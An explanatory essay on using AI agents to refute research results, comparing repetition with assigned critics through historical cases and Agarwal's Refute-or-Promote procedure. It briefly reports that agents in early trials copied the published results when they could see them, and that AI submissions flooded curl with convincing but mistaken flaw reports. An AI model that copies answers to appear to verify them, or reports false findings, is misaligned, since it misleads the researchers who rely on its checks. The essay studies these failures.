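# Assigning AI agents to refute research results

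## Repeating a result and trying to refute it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing and running code, and reporting what it found. Researchers use agents to produce research results and, increasingly, to check them. A checking agent can repeat the work and compare the outcomes, or it can try to show that the result is wrong. Scientists did both long before AI, and many treat successful repetition as the usual sign that a finding is reliable. Agents now let researchers run both kinds of check with little effort, so it matters in practice whether an agent assigned to refute a result will find errors that repetition misses.

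Project APE, at the University of Zurich, uses AI to write economics papers from start to finish. *Verifying the Verifiers*, by two economists there (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), starts from the premise that nobody can check thousands of such papers by hand. The two economists ran an AI verifier over 1,000 of them. According to an article in The Economist, quoted at length in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), the verifier found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842. The magazine also had a verification firm examine 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026, and the firm found a grave error in about one in ten. The Economist warns against comparing the two figures directly, and an AI verifier makes mistakes of its own. But even if the verifier was wrong about half of the 842 papers, some 420 seriously flawed ones would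 remain, and later authors or agents could build on any of them.

People have little incentive to do this checking themselves. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) notes that everyone benefits from verification, but the burden falls on the person who does it. The work takes time, journals seldom want it, and it can damage a career.

### One inflated score, two checks

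Suppose a laboratory reports that its new model correctly answers 90% of the questions on a 500-question mathematics test. Unknown to the laboratory, the training data included the answers, which someone had posted online, and the model partly remembers them. It would score 70% on new questions of the same difficulty.

*Regeneration* means producing a result again from the same question, data or method and comparing the outcomes, with no instruction to look for faults. A second team that runs the model on the same 500 questions gets 90%, and so does a tenth. The code works and the arithmetic is right, but readers wrongly conclude from the number that the model can do mathematics at this level.

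A *refuter* is a person or agent assigned to show that a given result is wrong. If a model scores 90%, for example, the refuter starts by asking how it could have got that score if it were worse than the score suggests. An obvious explanation is that the answers leaked into the training data. The refuter therefore searches that data for the questions, or rewords the questions and changes their numbers to see whether the score drops. If it falls to 70%, the refuter has an *objection*, which is a specific fault it says it has found, and can support it with a test it has run rather than only an argument about the text.

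The difficult step is thinking of the leak. In an experiment on economic theory papers, described in the Economist article that Cowen quotes, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace the person who suspects it. AI does much better on errors that fit a known catalogue, and the best model in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's benchmark now catches 99% of them.

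That last figure measures *recall*, the share of real errors that a checker finds. If the laboratory's report contains five real errors and the refuter finds three, recall is 60%. *Precision* is the share of a checker's objections that are correct, so if three of four objections are correct, precision is 75%. The fourth objection is a *false refutation*. The refuter might have mistaken a chance resemblance between a question and a web page for a leak. The term also covers an objection that is true but harmless. If only two of the 500 answers had leaked, removing those questions would change the score by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the refuter would be wrong to claim that the result no longer held.

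Regeneration comes in several strengths, and it would be unfair to judge it by the weakest. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the economists Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson. A checker can rerun the original code on the original data, write new code from the paper's description and apply it to the same data, or try reasonable alternative analyses. Replication goes further and applies similar methods to new data. In the case of the inflated score, any check that reuses the old questions will give a result close to 90%. New questions would expose the problem even if nobody suspected a leak, provided they really were new. Repetition can therefore catch this error, but only in its most demanding form and partly by luck, whereas a refuter chooses new questions deliberately.

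### Why repetitions share faults

Ten repetitions of a result count as ten separate pieces of evidence only if the repeaters make their mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification and the system takes the majority output, on the theory that different programmers will make different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had students at two universities write 27 versions of a small missile-defence program and ran each on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. Given the individual failure rates, independent failures would have led two or more versions to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs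 eight versions failed at once. Roughly half of all the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at a chosen point is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of the two cases. The students had instructions not to discuss the project, and some faults appeared in programs from both universities. They made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Knight and Leveson also suggest that ordinary testing may remove the unusual, individual mistakes and leave the common misunderstandings behind.

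The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failure predicts, not that it never works. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question is current again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Ten agents built on the same model presumably have more in common than the students from two universities who wrote the programs for the experiment.

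### Severe tests

The tenth rerun lacks what philosophers of science call severity. Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a real attempt to refute the theory, with a test the theory could have failed. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, later turned this into a condition on tests. A claim passes a *severe* test when the data agree with it and the test would probably have come out worse for the claim if it were false.

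In the example of the inflated score, if the answers leaked, a rerun on the same questions would almost certainly not reveal it, so passing the rerun is no evidence against a leak. Rewording the questions would very probably reveal it, so a score of 90% on the reworded test is some reason to trust the model. Severity depends on the error being tested for, though, and the plain rerun is an excellent test for a typing mistake in the published number.

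Wanting to refute a result does not make a test severe either. A refuter might reword the questions so clumsily that no model could answer them, then report the drop in scores as proof that the original questions had leaked. A sound result would have failed that test too. A useful evaluation of checking therefore has to cover what happens to sound results as well as flawed ones.

### What survival is worth

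Let *p* be the share of results that are flawed before any check. Let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that the check exposes a flawed result, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that it rejects a sound one. The flawed results that slip through make up p(1 − d) of the total, and the sound results that come through make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that a result which has survived the check is still flawed is therefore

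**p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]**

In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 results are flawed. Regeneration exposes 7 of the 20 and rejects no sound results, so d = 0.35 and f = 0. A refuter exposes 12 of the flawed results and wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 sound ones, so d = 0.6 and f = 0.1.

| | Regeneration | Refuter |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed results exposed | 7 | 12 |
| Sound results rejected | 0 | 8 |
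| Results that survive | 93 | 80 |
| Flawed results among the survivors | 13 | 8 |
| Share of survivors that are flawed | 14% | 10% |

The refuter is the better choice here for a reader who wants only to know how far to trust a surviving result. However, it rejected eight sound results, while regeneration rejected none. The refuter's other 12 rejections were correct, which gives it a precision of 60%.

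By the formula, a refuter that still makes 12 detections could wrongly reject 30 of the 80 sound results, and 8 of its 58 survivors would be flawed, a slightly lower share than with regeneration. Anyone who judges a refuter only by its survivors will therefore tolerate the loss of many sound results. If the refuter rejects sound results as often as flawed ones, so that f equals d, 20% of the survivors are flawed, the same share as before checking.

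The comparison also assumes that only one team repeats each result. If a second team repeated all the results that survived the first, and its misses were independent of the first team's, it would expose another 35% of the 13 remaining flaws. That would leave about eight and a half flawed results among roughly 88, just under 10%, so two independent repetitions would do as well as the refuter without rejecting any sound results. But if the second team overlooked exactly what the first did, 13 flawed results would remain among 93, and adding more teams with the same misses wouldn't help. Knight and Leveson's programmers fell between those two extremes. A good part of the case for refuters therefore depends on correlated misses, the tendency of several checkers to overlook the same errors more often than chance would predict. A second refuter might also overlook the same errors as the first.

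### The Benveniste affair

In 1988 one result went through both kinds of check in public. Jacques Benveniste ran an allergy research unit near Paris for INSERM, the French national institute of medical research. His team studied basophils, white blood cells that release histamine and change how they stain when they meet an antibody called anti-IgE. *Human basophil degranulation triggered by very dilute antiserum against IgE* (1988) reported that the cells still reacted after the antiserum was diluted by up to 1 in 10^120, although by calculation no molecule of the antibody could remain. The share of cells that reacted rose and fell as the dilution increased, with peaks of 40 to 60%. If true, the result would lend support to homeopathy and contradict a good deal of chemistry.

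The sociologist Kaufmann (1993) describes in *L'affaire de la mémoire de l'eau* how the paper came to be published. Benveniste submitted it to Nature in June 1986. The referees found no particular fault but thought the results unbelievable, and in November the editor, John Maddox, said he would publish only if independent laboratories reproduced them. During 1987 two laboratories in Israel repeated the experiments, and groups in Milan and Toronto supplied preliminary confirmations. Including Benveniste's in France, five laboratories in four countries had now taken part. Nature published the paper on 30 June 1988 with an editorial inviting readers "with a flair for picking holes in other people's work" to suggest further tests (quoted in The Scientist's *Contrary to Nature?*, 1988).

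The repetitions were less independent than the list of countries suggests. Elisabeth Davenas, the biochemist in Benveniste's unit who specialised in the technique, travelled to Israel and took part in the work there. In *When Not to Believe the Unbelievable*, the physician Sampson (1989) found from a close reading of the original paper that the standard for a successful repetition was also loose. The paper allowed the pattern of peaks to shift by one or two dilutions from one series to the next, though a peak lay on average only about four dilutions from the neighbouring troughs. It also counted a laboratory as agreeing if the laboratory saw activity in any part of the high-dilution range. The same dilution could therefore show activity in one series and fall near a trough in the next, and both series could count as confirmation.

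After publication, Maddox went to the French laboratory with James Randi, a stage magician, and Walter Stewart, who investigated scientific misconduct. The biochemist Elie Shneour, writing alongside Sampson, explains why blinding mattered. It is often hard to tell under the microscope whether a basophil has reacted, and competent observers can disagree. Someone who knows which tube ought to show an effect can unintentionally count more reacting cells there. In a blind run, the observer counts every sample before anyone reveals which tube held what. According to Time's *The Water That Lost Its Memory*, the team wrapped the codes in tinfoil, sealed them in an envelope and stuck it to the ceiling. By the count in Science Frontiers, four of the seven repetitions were positive and three were negative, and the three negative runs were the only double-blind ones. The investigators reported that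 the laboratory had made no substantial effort to rule out systematic error, including observer bias.

The earlier repetitions could show that the counts were not a single accident in one French laboratory, but not whether they came from a real effect of the water or a shared way of reading slides. The blind runs could distinguish between the two, since a real effect should persist when the observer does not know which tube is which. They could not identify the source of the earlier positive counts. Shneour thought an undiscovered artefact was the most likely explanation and argued against fraud. The investigators' report did not allege fraud either, although two of the three investigators later did.

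This refutation also had weaknesses. The Scientist asked why the team included no immunologist and why Nature had not sent it before publishing the paper. According to Kaufmann, Benveniste had proposed such a visit several times and Maddox had declined. Randi did magic tricks during one crucial test, and Benveniste called the visit a masquerade. Three failed runs in a laboratory under that much strain would be weak evidence on their own, but Dutch and English groups later tried the experiment and also found no effect. Benveniste complained that the English group had not followed his method.

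So repetition strengthened the refutation itself. The blind runs were also repetitions, done in the same laboratory with the same technique, but the investigators changed one condition to test for a particular error.

### What regeneration can see

Unlike a search for faults, regenerating a result requires no theory of what went wrong, so an agent can apply the same procedure to every paper in a field. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, did nearly that for the five leading general-interest economics journals. Their workflow takes an article's replication package, the data and code that its authors deposit with the journal, tries to rerun the original calculations and compares the output with the published findings. Across 4,452 packages, it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices.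 Many earlier large studies covered dozens or hundreds of articles, and a panel of critics would be unlikely to get through thousands. The count of 3,460 does not separate misprinted digits from wrong headline numbers.

Such a workflow detects errors that leave a mismatch between the data, the code and the paper. Simpler tools already catch some of these errors. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) lists missing files, file paths that work only on the author's computer, and reported values that the shared code never computes. Some failures to reproduce a result reflect problems with the shared data and code more than with the finding. In *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), an AI workflow reproduced 87% of 92 studies that used a common method of causal inference, and the failures came from incomplete materials.

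The errors a rerun can detect depend on where it starts. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that checked 64 articles from one psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Most of the problems arose between the raw data and the final dataset, where researchers clean the data, exclude participants and construct variables. A rerun that starts from the final dataset does not check those steps.

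An agent that writes its own code can find faults that rerunning the original code would hide. Kohler and colleagues gave agents the original data from 48 social-science papers, a description of the methods, and the results tables with the numbers blanked out, but not the original code. For the three best agents, 85 to 91% of the recomputed coefficients had the same sign as the published ones. Where the numbers differed, the usual cause was that the paper described its own method incompletely. Blanking out the numbers mattered because agents in early trials often copied the published results when they could see them, and a copied result doesn't check anything.

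A result can reproduce even when the code behind it contains an error. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) examined 110 economics and political science papers. More than 85% of the results were fully computationally reproducible, yet about 25% of the studies contained coding errors, excluding minor problems such as broken file paths. If both shares count papers, at least one paper in ten reproduced in full despite a coding error. The published version (Brodeur, 2026) adds that the sample came from journals that enforce data sharing, so the reproduction rate is probably higher than in the literature as a whole.

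Schwartz and colleagues did more than regenerate results. For 1,908 articles, their workflow also tested how much dropping a small amount of data changed a reported estimate. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed an estimate by more than 100%. This is one way to look for how a result might fail, but it applies the same check to every article. It would not reveal the leak in the mathematics test, because dropping one of the 500 questions would leave the score at 90% when all the others had leaked too.

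## What adversarial collaboration and red teams show about appointed critics

Scientists and organisations have long appointed critics in three ways that are easy to confuse. In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers with opposing views design a test together and agree, before they see any data, what each outcome would mean. In a *red-team review*, the authors or an institution pay or order outsiders to find faults in a piece of work, and the outsiders need not have a view on the question. A *devil's advocate* is a member of a group who argues against the group's preferred view without holding the opposite one.

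FORRT's *Red Teams*, a glossary entry from a network that promotes reproducible research, traces the red team to military exercises in which one group attacks and another defends. *Tech Firms Hire 'Red Teams.' Scientists Should, Too* (2020), a news article on Slashdot, calls red-team members "devil's advocates." The distinction matters because these critics have different reasons to object. An opponent wants a rival theory to win, a hired reviewer works for a fee, and a devil's advocate follows instructions. An AI agent told to refute a result is more like the hired reviewer and the devil's advocate than like the opponent.

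### Opponents who design the test together

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez both studied how goals affect people's work, and their results conflicted. Erez had found that people perform better when they help set their own goals, while Latham had found that assigned goals work just as well if they are equally difficult. In 1988 they published *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* with Edwin Locke, who acted as the neutral third party. They listed the differences between their procedures and designed four experiments to find out which ones mattered.

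Much of the disagreement depended on how the experimenter announced an assigned goal. Latham's experimenters had given a reason for it, while Erez's had simply stated it. People who heard a reason did about as well as people who had helped to choose the goal. Each original finding could therefore be correct for the procedure that produced it. A faithful rerun of either laboratory's experiment would presumably have reproduced its result without resolving the conflict.

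The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked out a similar procedure about ten years later without knowing of theirs. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented it as a new method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged the earlier work after Locke pointed it out.

Under their protocol, the opponents first agree on an experiment that could count against either side's claim. Each side identifies results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and explains in advance how it would interpret an unwelcome outcome. An arbiter, a colleague whom both sides trust, records these predictions so that nobody can misremember them. The arbiter also settles disagreements, controls the data, and may publish with one side alone if the other refuses to cooperate. Both sides accept from the start that the first experiment will be inconclusive, and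 each may then propose another. The opponents publish a single article, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree.

Their own dispute was about the Linda problem. Participants read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed the error, called the conjunction effect, to people judging how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group.

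The error often disappeared when researchers asked how many of 100 such women fitted each description, but not when different people judged each description. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was causing the error. In "we invited friends and colleagues", "and" includes everyone who is either a friend or a colleague, and some participants might have read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way. Hertwig predicted that the error would vanish if the phrase became "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman predicted it would not.

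Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. Each group of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one of the descriptions. In some versions they also estimated the numbers for unrelated "filler" descriptions, such as high school teachers.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Agreed first experiment, one filler | Hertwig's experiment, no fillers | Kahneman's experiment, five fillers |
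|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman, since the error was as large with the new wording. Hertwig thought the filler might be distorting the estimates and proposed removing it. The error then disappeared with "and are" but persisted with "and", as Hertwig had predicted for the first experiment. Kahneman responded with an experiment in which participants saw five fillers and ranked all the descriptions before estimating, and the error returned with both wordings. Nobody involved had expected the fillers to matter this much.

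The collaboration reported by Mellers and colleagues did not end in agreement. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers while barely changing the one for "and are", so a researcher could apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing fillers. Kahneman thought having something to compare pushed people back towards judging by resemblance. But Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one of the causes, and Kahneman accepted that people overcome the tendency to judge by resemblance under some conditions.

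Both follow-up experiments came from a participant who had just seen an unwelcome result and had a theory about why it was misleading. A neutral team repeating the first experiment would have had no particular reason to remove the filler.

The joint result did not settle the question either. In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated and extended the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the conjunction effect with Linda, no support for the ambiguity explanation, and no effect with James, a second character from the original study. FORRT's replication database classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

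### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a much larger scale to test two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it through a wide network, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters locate that network mainly towards the back of the cortex. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. Its co-authors included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who support integrated information theory.

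*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reported the results of an experiment with 256 participants, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded brain activity in 120 of them with functional MRI and in 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. The theories' supporters helped design the experiment and agreed in advance on what would count as a failure, but researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. For the MRI and magnetoencephalography data, the analysts tuned their techniques on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

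Both theories failed on predictions that their supporters had accepted as important. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many prefrontal electrodes recorded a burst when the picture appeared, but in the planned analysis none of the 655 showed both bursts. The test was severe in Mayo's sense, because the same analysis found the pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about whether a picture showed a face or an object, but little or none about which way a face was turned, although the participants could plainly see it.

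Integrated information theory did better on duration. Twenty-five of the 657 electrodes towards the back of the cortex recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture did. But the theory also predicted that early visual areas in that region would stay synchronised throughout, and Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony. This failure is weaker evidence than the missing prefrontal burst, because only 12 electrodes were in those visual areas, while 472 were in the prefrontal cortex.

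The supporters kept their theories. The article included each camp's interpretation alongside that of the neutral researchers. Tononi, Koch and their colleague Melanie Boly took the results as evidence that the back of the cortex is sufficient for conscious experience. Dehaene stressed the prefrontal response when pictures appeared and disputed how much the missing response at the end should count. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, reports that workspace supporters have also published their own reading of the data.

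The experiment tested predictions about where and when brain activity should occur, so theorists in both camps can revise those details and keep the mathematical or computational core of their theories. The neutral researchers declined to give a verdict and asked readers to weigh the evidence for themselves.

Agreed rules did not make the wider field friendlier. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that in 2023, the year the consortium first announced results, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. The collaboration has continued despite this. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the two theories in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors again include supporters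 of both.

### How often opponents change their minds

Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock promote adversarial collaboration through a project at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Keep Your Enemies Close* (2022), written with Thomas Costello and Gregory Mitchell, they argue that the method will improve behavioural science. Researchers who test their own theories can choose measures that favour them and can attack a weak version of the other side's view. An opponent who has to approve the design will object to both. Clark and Tetlock expect that false claims would be discovered sooner if many researchers worked this way. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) adds that open-science practices cannot fully deal with contradictory findings, because career incentives still reward novelty and discourage publishing null results.

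It is hard to say how often participants change their minds, because the evidence consists of individual cases. Hertwig and Kahneman each conceded a little. Dehaene and Tononi kept their theories. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts how Koch conceded a bet to the philosopher David Chalmers about whether scientists would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years. Losing the bet did not require Koch to reject integrated information theory. In a lecture on adversarial collaboration for the website Edge, Kahneman said that people hardly ever change their minds about anything that matters.

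Mellers and colleagues would not have called that a failure of the method. They proposed to judge a collaboration by whether it produced surprising results and new hypotheses to test, and theirs did. This seems the right standard for error detection, since readers can learn from a failed prediction even if the person who made it refuses to.

A more serious limitation is that adversarial collaboration needs two willing camps with testable theories and some agreement about what counts as a fair test. Tetlock and Mitchell wrote in 2009 that it is "most feasible when least needed". It suits respectful disputes and is hardest to arrange when the sides accuse each other of bad faith. Most results also have no organised opposition.

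### Five hired critics

In 2020 the psychologist Nicholas Coles offered an unpublished manuscript to hired critics, in a project that he, Leo Tiokhin, Ruben Arslan, Daniël Lakens and colleagues called the Red Team Challenge. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, report that 22 people volunteered. The organisers drew five at random to cover the psychology of emotion, study design, statistics and computational reproducibility, plus a "wildcard" place for someone with other skills. Each had three weeks and full access to the manuscript, materials, data and code.

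Each red team member received $200 whatever they found. The organisers promised to give $100 to charity for each new "critical problem", up to $2,000, according to the announcement reprinted in *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team* (2020). They considered making the critics co-authors but saw a conflict of interest, because a critic who found a problem serious enough to stop the paper from being published would also lose a publication. Arslan was the *adjudicator* (the person, agent or procedure that decides whether an objection stands), and was chosen partly for a record of scepticism about the research plans.

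The five critics filed 107 reports, which Arslan judged to contain 18 distinct critical issues. Five were major, and two of those concerned previously unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation. The other three were a flawed power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplement, and missing information about the sample. Most of the remaining issues were minor, and Arslan priced them at $10 or $20 instead of the advertised $100, so the charity received $660. Coles and the other authors delayed submitting the paper and began a new study to address some of the problems, which is probably the best evidence that the criticism was worth having.

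The figures do not establish how accurate the red team was. The number of critical issues was only about a sixth of the number of reports, but the other reports were not necessarily mistaken, since some could have repeated a colleague's point or raised something true but trivial. The red team's precision therefore can't be calculated from these figures. Its recall can't be either, because nobody knows how many errors the manuscript contained. The trial also had no second group reviewing the same manuscript in the ordinary way. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that such a review can be done.

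Tiago Lubiana, the red team's wildcard, was a doctoral student in bioinformatics who had never reviewed a paper. Lubiana (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)*, writes that the analysis code was better than most code in biology. "But I was being paid to review it," Lubiana adds, "so I had to find something." Lubiana's 11 reports mostly suggested tidying the code, for example with clearer variable names and less repetition, although Arslan judged one to be a major issue. The fee did not depend on finding anything, and critics told the organisers that the charity donations hardly motivated them. Being assigned to find faults was apparently enough to make a critic object to good work.

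Critics with the same assignment also wrote very different numbers of reports. Lubiana's 11 reports were the median for the team, so the two most prolific members must have written at least 74 of the 107 between them. A different draw from the 22 volunteers could have produced a very different set of reports.

Hiring critics has a clear advantage over offering a standing bounty for errors because the authors know how many people checked the paper, as Arslan noted in the announcement. If five paid reviewers with full access had found nothing, that would have been some evidence that the paper was sound, whereas a bounty may go unclaimed just because nobody read the paper.

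It also matters who appoints the critics. A commenter on the same announcement described managers who dislike a finding and appoint loyal experts as a "red team" to overrule it. Coles, by contrast, wanted to hear about problems before publication.

### Whether an assigned critic helps

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a group gains anything by assigning a member to disagree. Charlan Nemeth is the best-known sceptic. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers had small groups discuss a problem while one person argued against the majority. In some groups that person sincerely held the minority view. In others the majority knew that the dissenter was playing devil's advocate. Some of these majorities knew that the dissenter really held the minority view, some knew that the dissenter really disagreed with it, and some didn't know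 the dissenter's real opinion. Sincere dissent led the rest of the group to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

Even the advocates who believed what they were arguing had less effect than the authentic dissenters. Listeners seem to use the advocate's role as an excuse to discount the argument. In a companion experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

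Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), is more favourable to assigned critics. In a typical experiment, participants faced a business problem and read an expert's advice. Some read only the advice, some also read a critique of its assumptions (devil's advocacy), and others also read a rival plan built on contrary assumptions (dialectical inquiry). On average, people who read the critique made better decisions than those who read only the advice. The evidence that adding a rival plan improved decisions was less clear.

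Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth mainly compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey, made both comparisons in one experiment with 201 employees and managers. Members of each three-person group either all preferred the same option or really disagreed, and some groups of each kind used the devil's advocacy technique. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

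An assigned critic is probably better than none, at least when the critique is substantial and written, and a sincere opponent is better still if one can be found. The companion experiment casts some doubt on whether an assigned critic is better than none, since a group that responds to a token critic by becoming surer of itself may be worse off than before. All these experiments measured how dissent affects the people who hear it. None tested whether a sincere critic finds more real errors in a research result than an assigned one, which is the more important question for checking.

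### What carries over to AI agents

The procedural parts of these methods are easy to apply to AI agents. Before a refuter runs a test, the refuter and the agent that produced the result can each write down which outcomes would count against the result, and a third party can hold those predictions and the data. A refuter can also receive the kinds of code, data and materials that the Red Team Challenge gave its critics. These are all part of the *brief*, meaning the instructions, materials and tools a refuter is given, and they take very little effort to provide when the participants are programs.

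An AI agent does not share a human opponent's motives. It has no career to protect, so it has no reason to spare a senior colleague or to save a paper it hopes to co-author. For the same reason, a careless objection has no consequences for the agent unless the people running the check penalize such objections. Lubiana, who was in a similar position, took comfort in thinking that a poor review would probably do no professional harm.

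An agent also has no theory that it has spent years defending. This may be the greater loss, because Hertwig got the idea of removing the filler from his theory. The agent's brief can include a rival theory and an instruction to look for evidence for it, but somebody has to think of that theory first. Otherwise the agent must come up with a rival explanation itself, which was also the difficult step with the leaked mathematics test.

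Because one model can be told to take either side, researchers can run an experiment that would be hard to run with people. They can give the same agent the same result twice, once to refute and once to defend, and repeat this with results they know to be sound or flawed. If the agent attacks the sound results as often and as persuasively as the flawed ones, its objections reflect only the assignment. But two copies of a model that argue with each other differ less than Hertwig and Kahneman did, because they have the same training and may both overlook the same missing experiment.

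An agent's lack of conviction matters much less when it can run an *executed test*, a check that runs code, an experiment or a formal proof. Nemeth's groups could discount an argument because they knew the speaker was playing a part. But if a refuter properly rewords the questions on the mathematics test and the score falls, the drop is the same whether or not the refuter believed there was a leak. A refuter that can only argue about the text is much closer to a devil's advocate, and its readers know it was told to object.

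## How AI agents are set to refute a result

Anyone who assigns an AI agent to refute a result must choose what to tell the agent to do, how much of the author's reasoning to show it, which materials to give it, which model to run, and what to accept as proof. Each choice guards against a different way the check can fail.

| Choice | Options | Failure to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Disprove the result, or review or improve it | The agent approves the work and suggests small changes |
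| Context | The claim alone, or the author's reasoning as well | The agent follows the author into the same mistake |
| Access | The paper alone, or also the code, data and run logs | The paper describes work that nobody did in that form |
| Model | The author's model family, or another | The author and the refuter have the same blind spot |
| Proof | An argument, or an executed test | A persuasive argument settles the matter and is wrong |

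### A procedure for rejecting false alarms

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a procedure that makes all five choices explicit. Agarwal developed it over 31 days while using AI agents to look for flaws in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the text of the C++ programming standard. Agents produce many convincing but mistaken reports of flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their reward scheme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Here the result to be refuted is a claim that some software has a flaw. A refuter tries to show that the flaw does not exist or could never matter in practice, so a false refutation discards a report of a real flaw.

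At least three agents first search for candidate flaws in parallel. Each searches a different part of the program with different background material, such as a history of past defects or a list of recently edited code. Before reporting a candidate, an agent must explain why it might be harmless. The candidate then goes through four stages.

In Stage A, an advocate agent argues that the flaw is real while two refuters try to show that it is not. The refuters see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning. The claim survives only if the advocate plausibly explains how someone could exploit the flaw and neither refuter finds anything in the code that rules it out. Stage B uses two advocates and three refuters, which start with different amounts of information. One refuter reads all the earlier agents' conclusions, another sees only the claim, and a third, running on a stronger model, gets a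 selective summary.

In Stage C, an agent has to run the software and demonstrate the flaw, on rented cloud machines if necessary. Refuters also challenge the flaw's severity score, and they lowered it in eight of the nine cases that Agarwal measured. In Stage D, an agent from a different model family receives a short summary and some places in the code to start from, and writes its own critique. If it refutes only part of the claim, the candidate goes back to an earlier stage for repair.

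The advocates are there to protect real flaws, since a refuter with no opponent could do its job by rejecting everything.

The procedure rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. The procedure changed during the campaign, and Agarwal matched the rejections to the four stages afterwards, but no second person checked the classification. For two programs that went through the settled protocol, it rejected 25 of 30 candidates. Agarwal estimates that Stage A removed about 63% of all candidates and Stage B about 42% of the rest. These stage figures are only rough, because together they account for some 134 rejections and leave almost none for the other stages, although Agarwal credits the outside critic alone with about five.

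A high rejection rate does not show that the refuters were right, because an agent that rejected four in five candidates at random would produce the same figure. Better evidence is that outsiders accepted some of the surviving claims. Four flaws received identifiers in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the C++ standard committee accepted a correction to its working draft. Some survivors were clearly sound, but Agarwal did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many sound candidates the refuters rejected.

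Agarwal also ran the campaign alone, chose the targets, rewrote the rules after failures and could overrule the agents. The campaign included no ablation (removing one part of a procedure to see what changes), so its results don't show which of the five choices kept the mistaken reports out.

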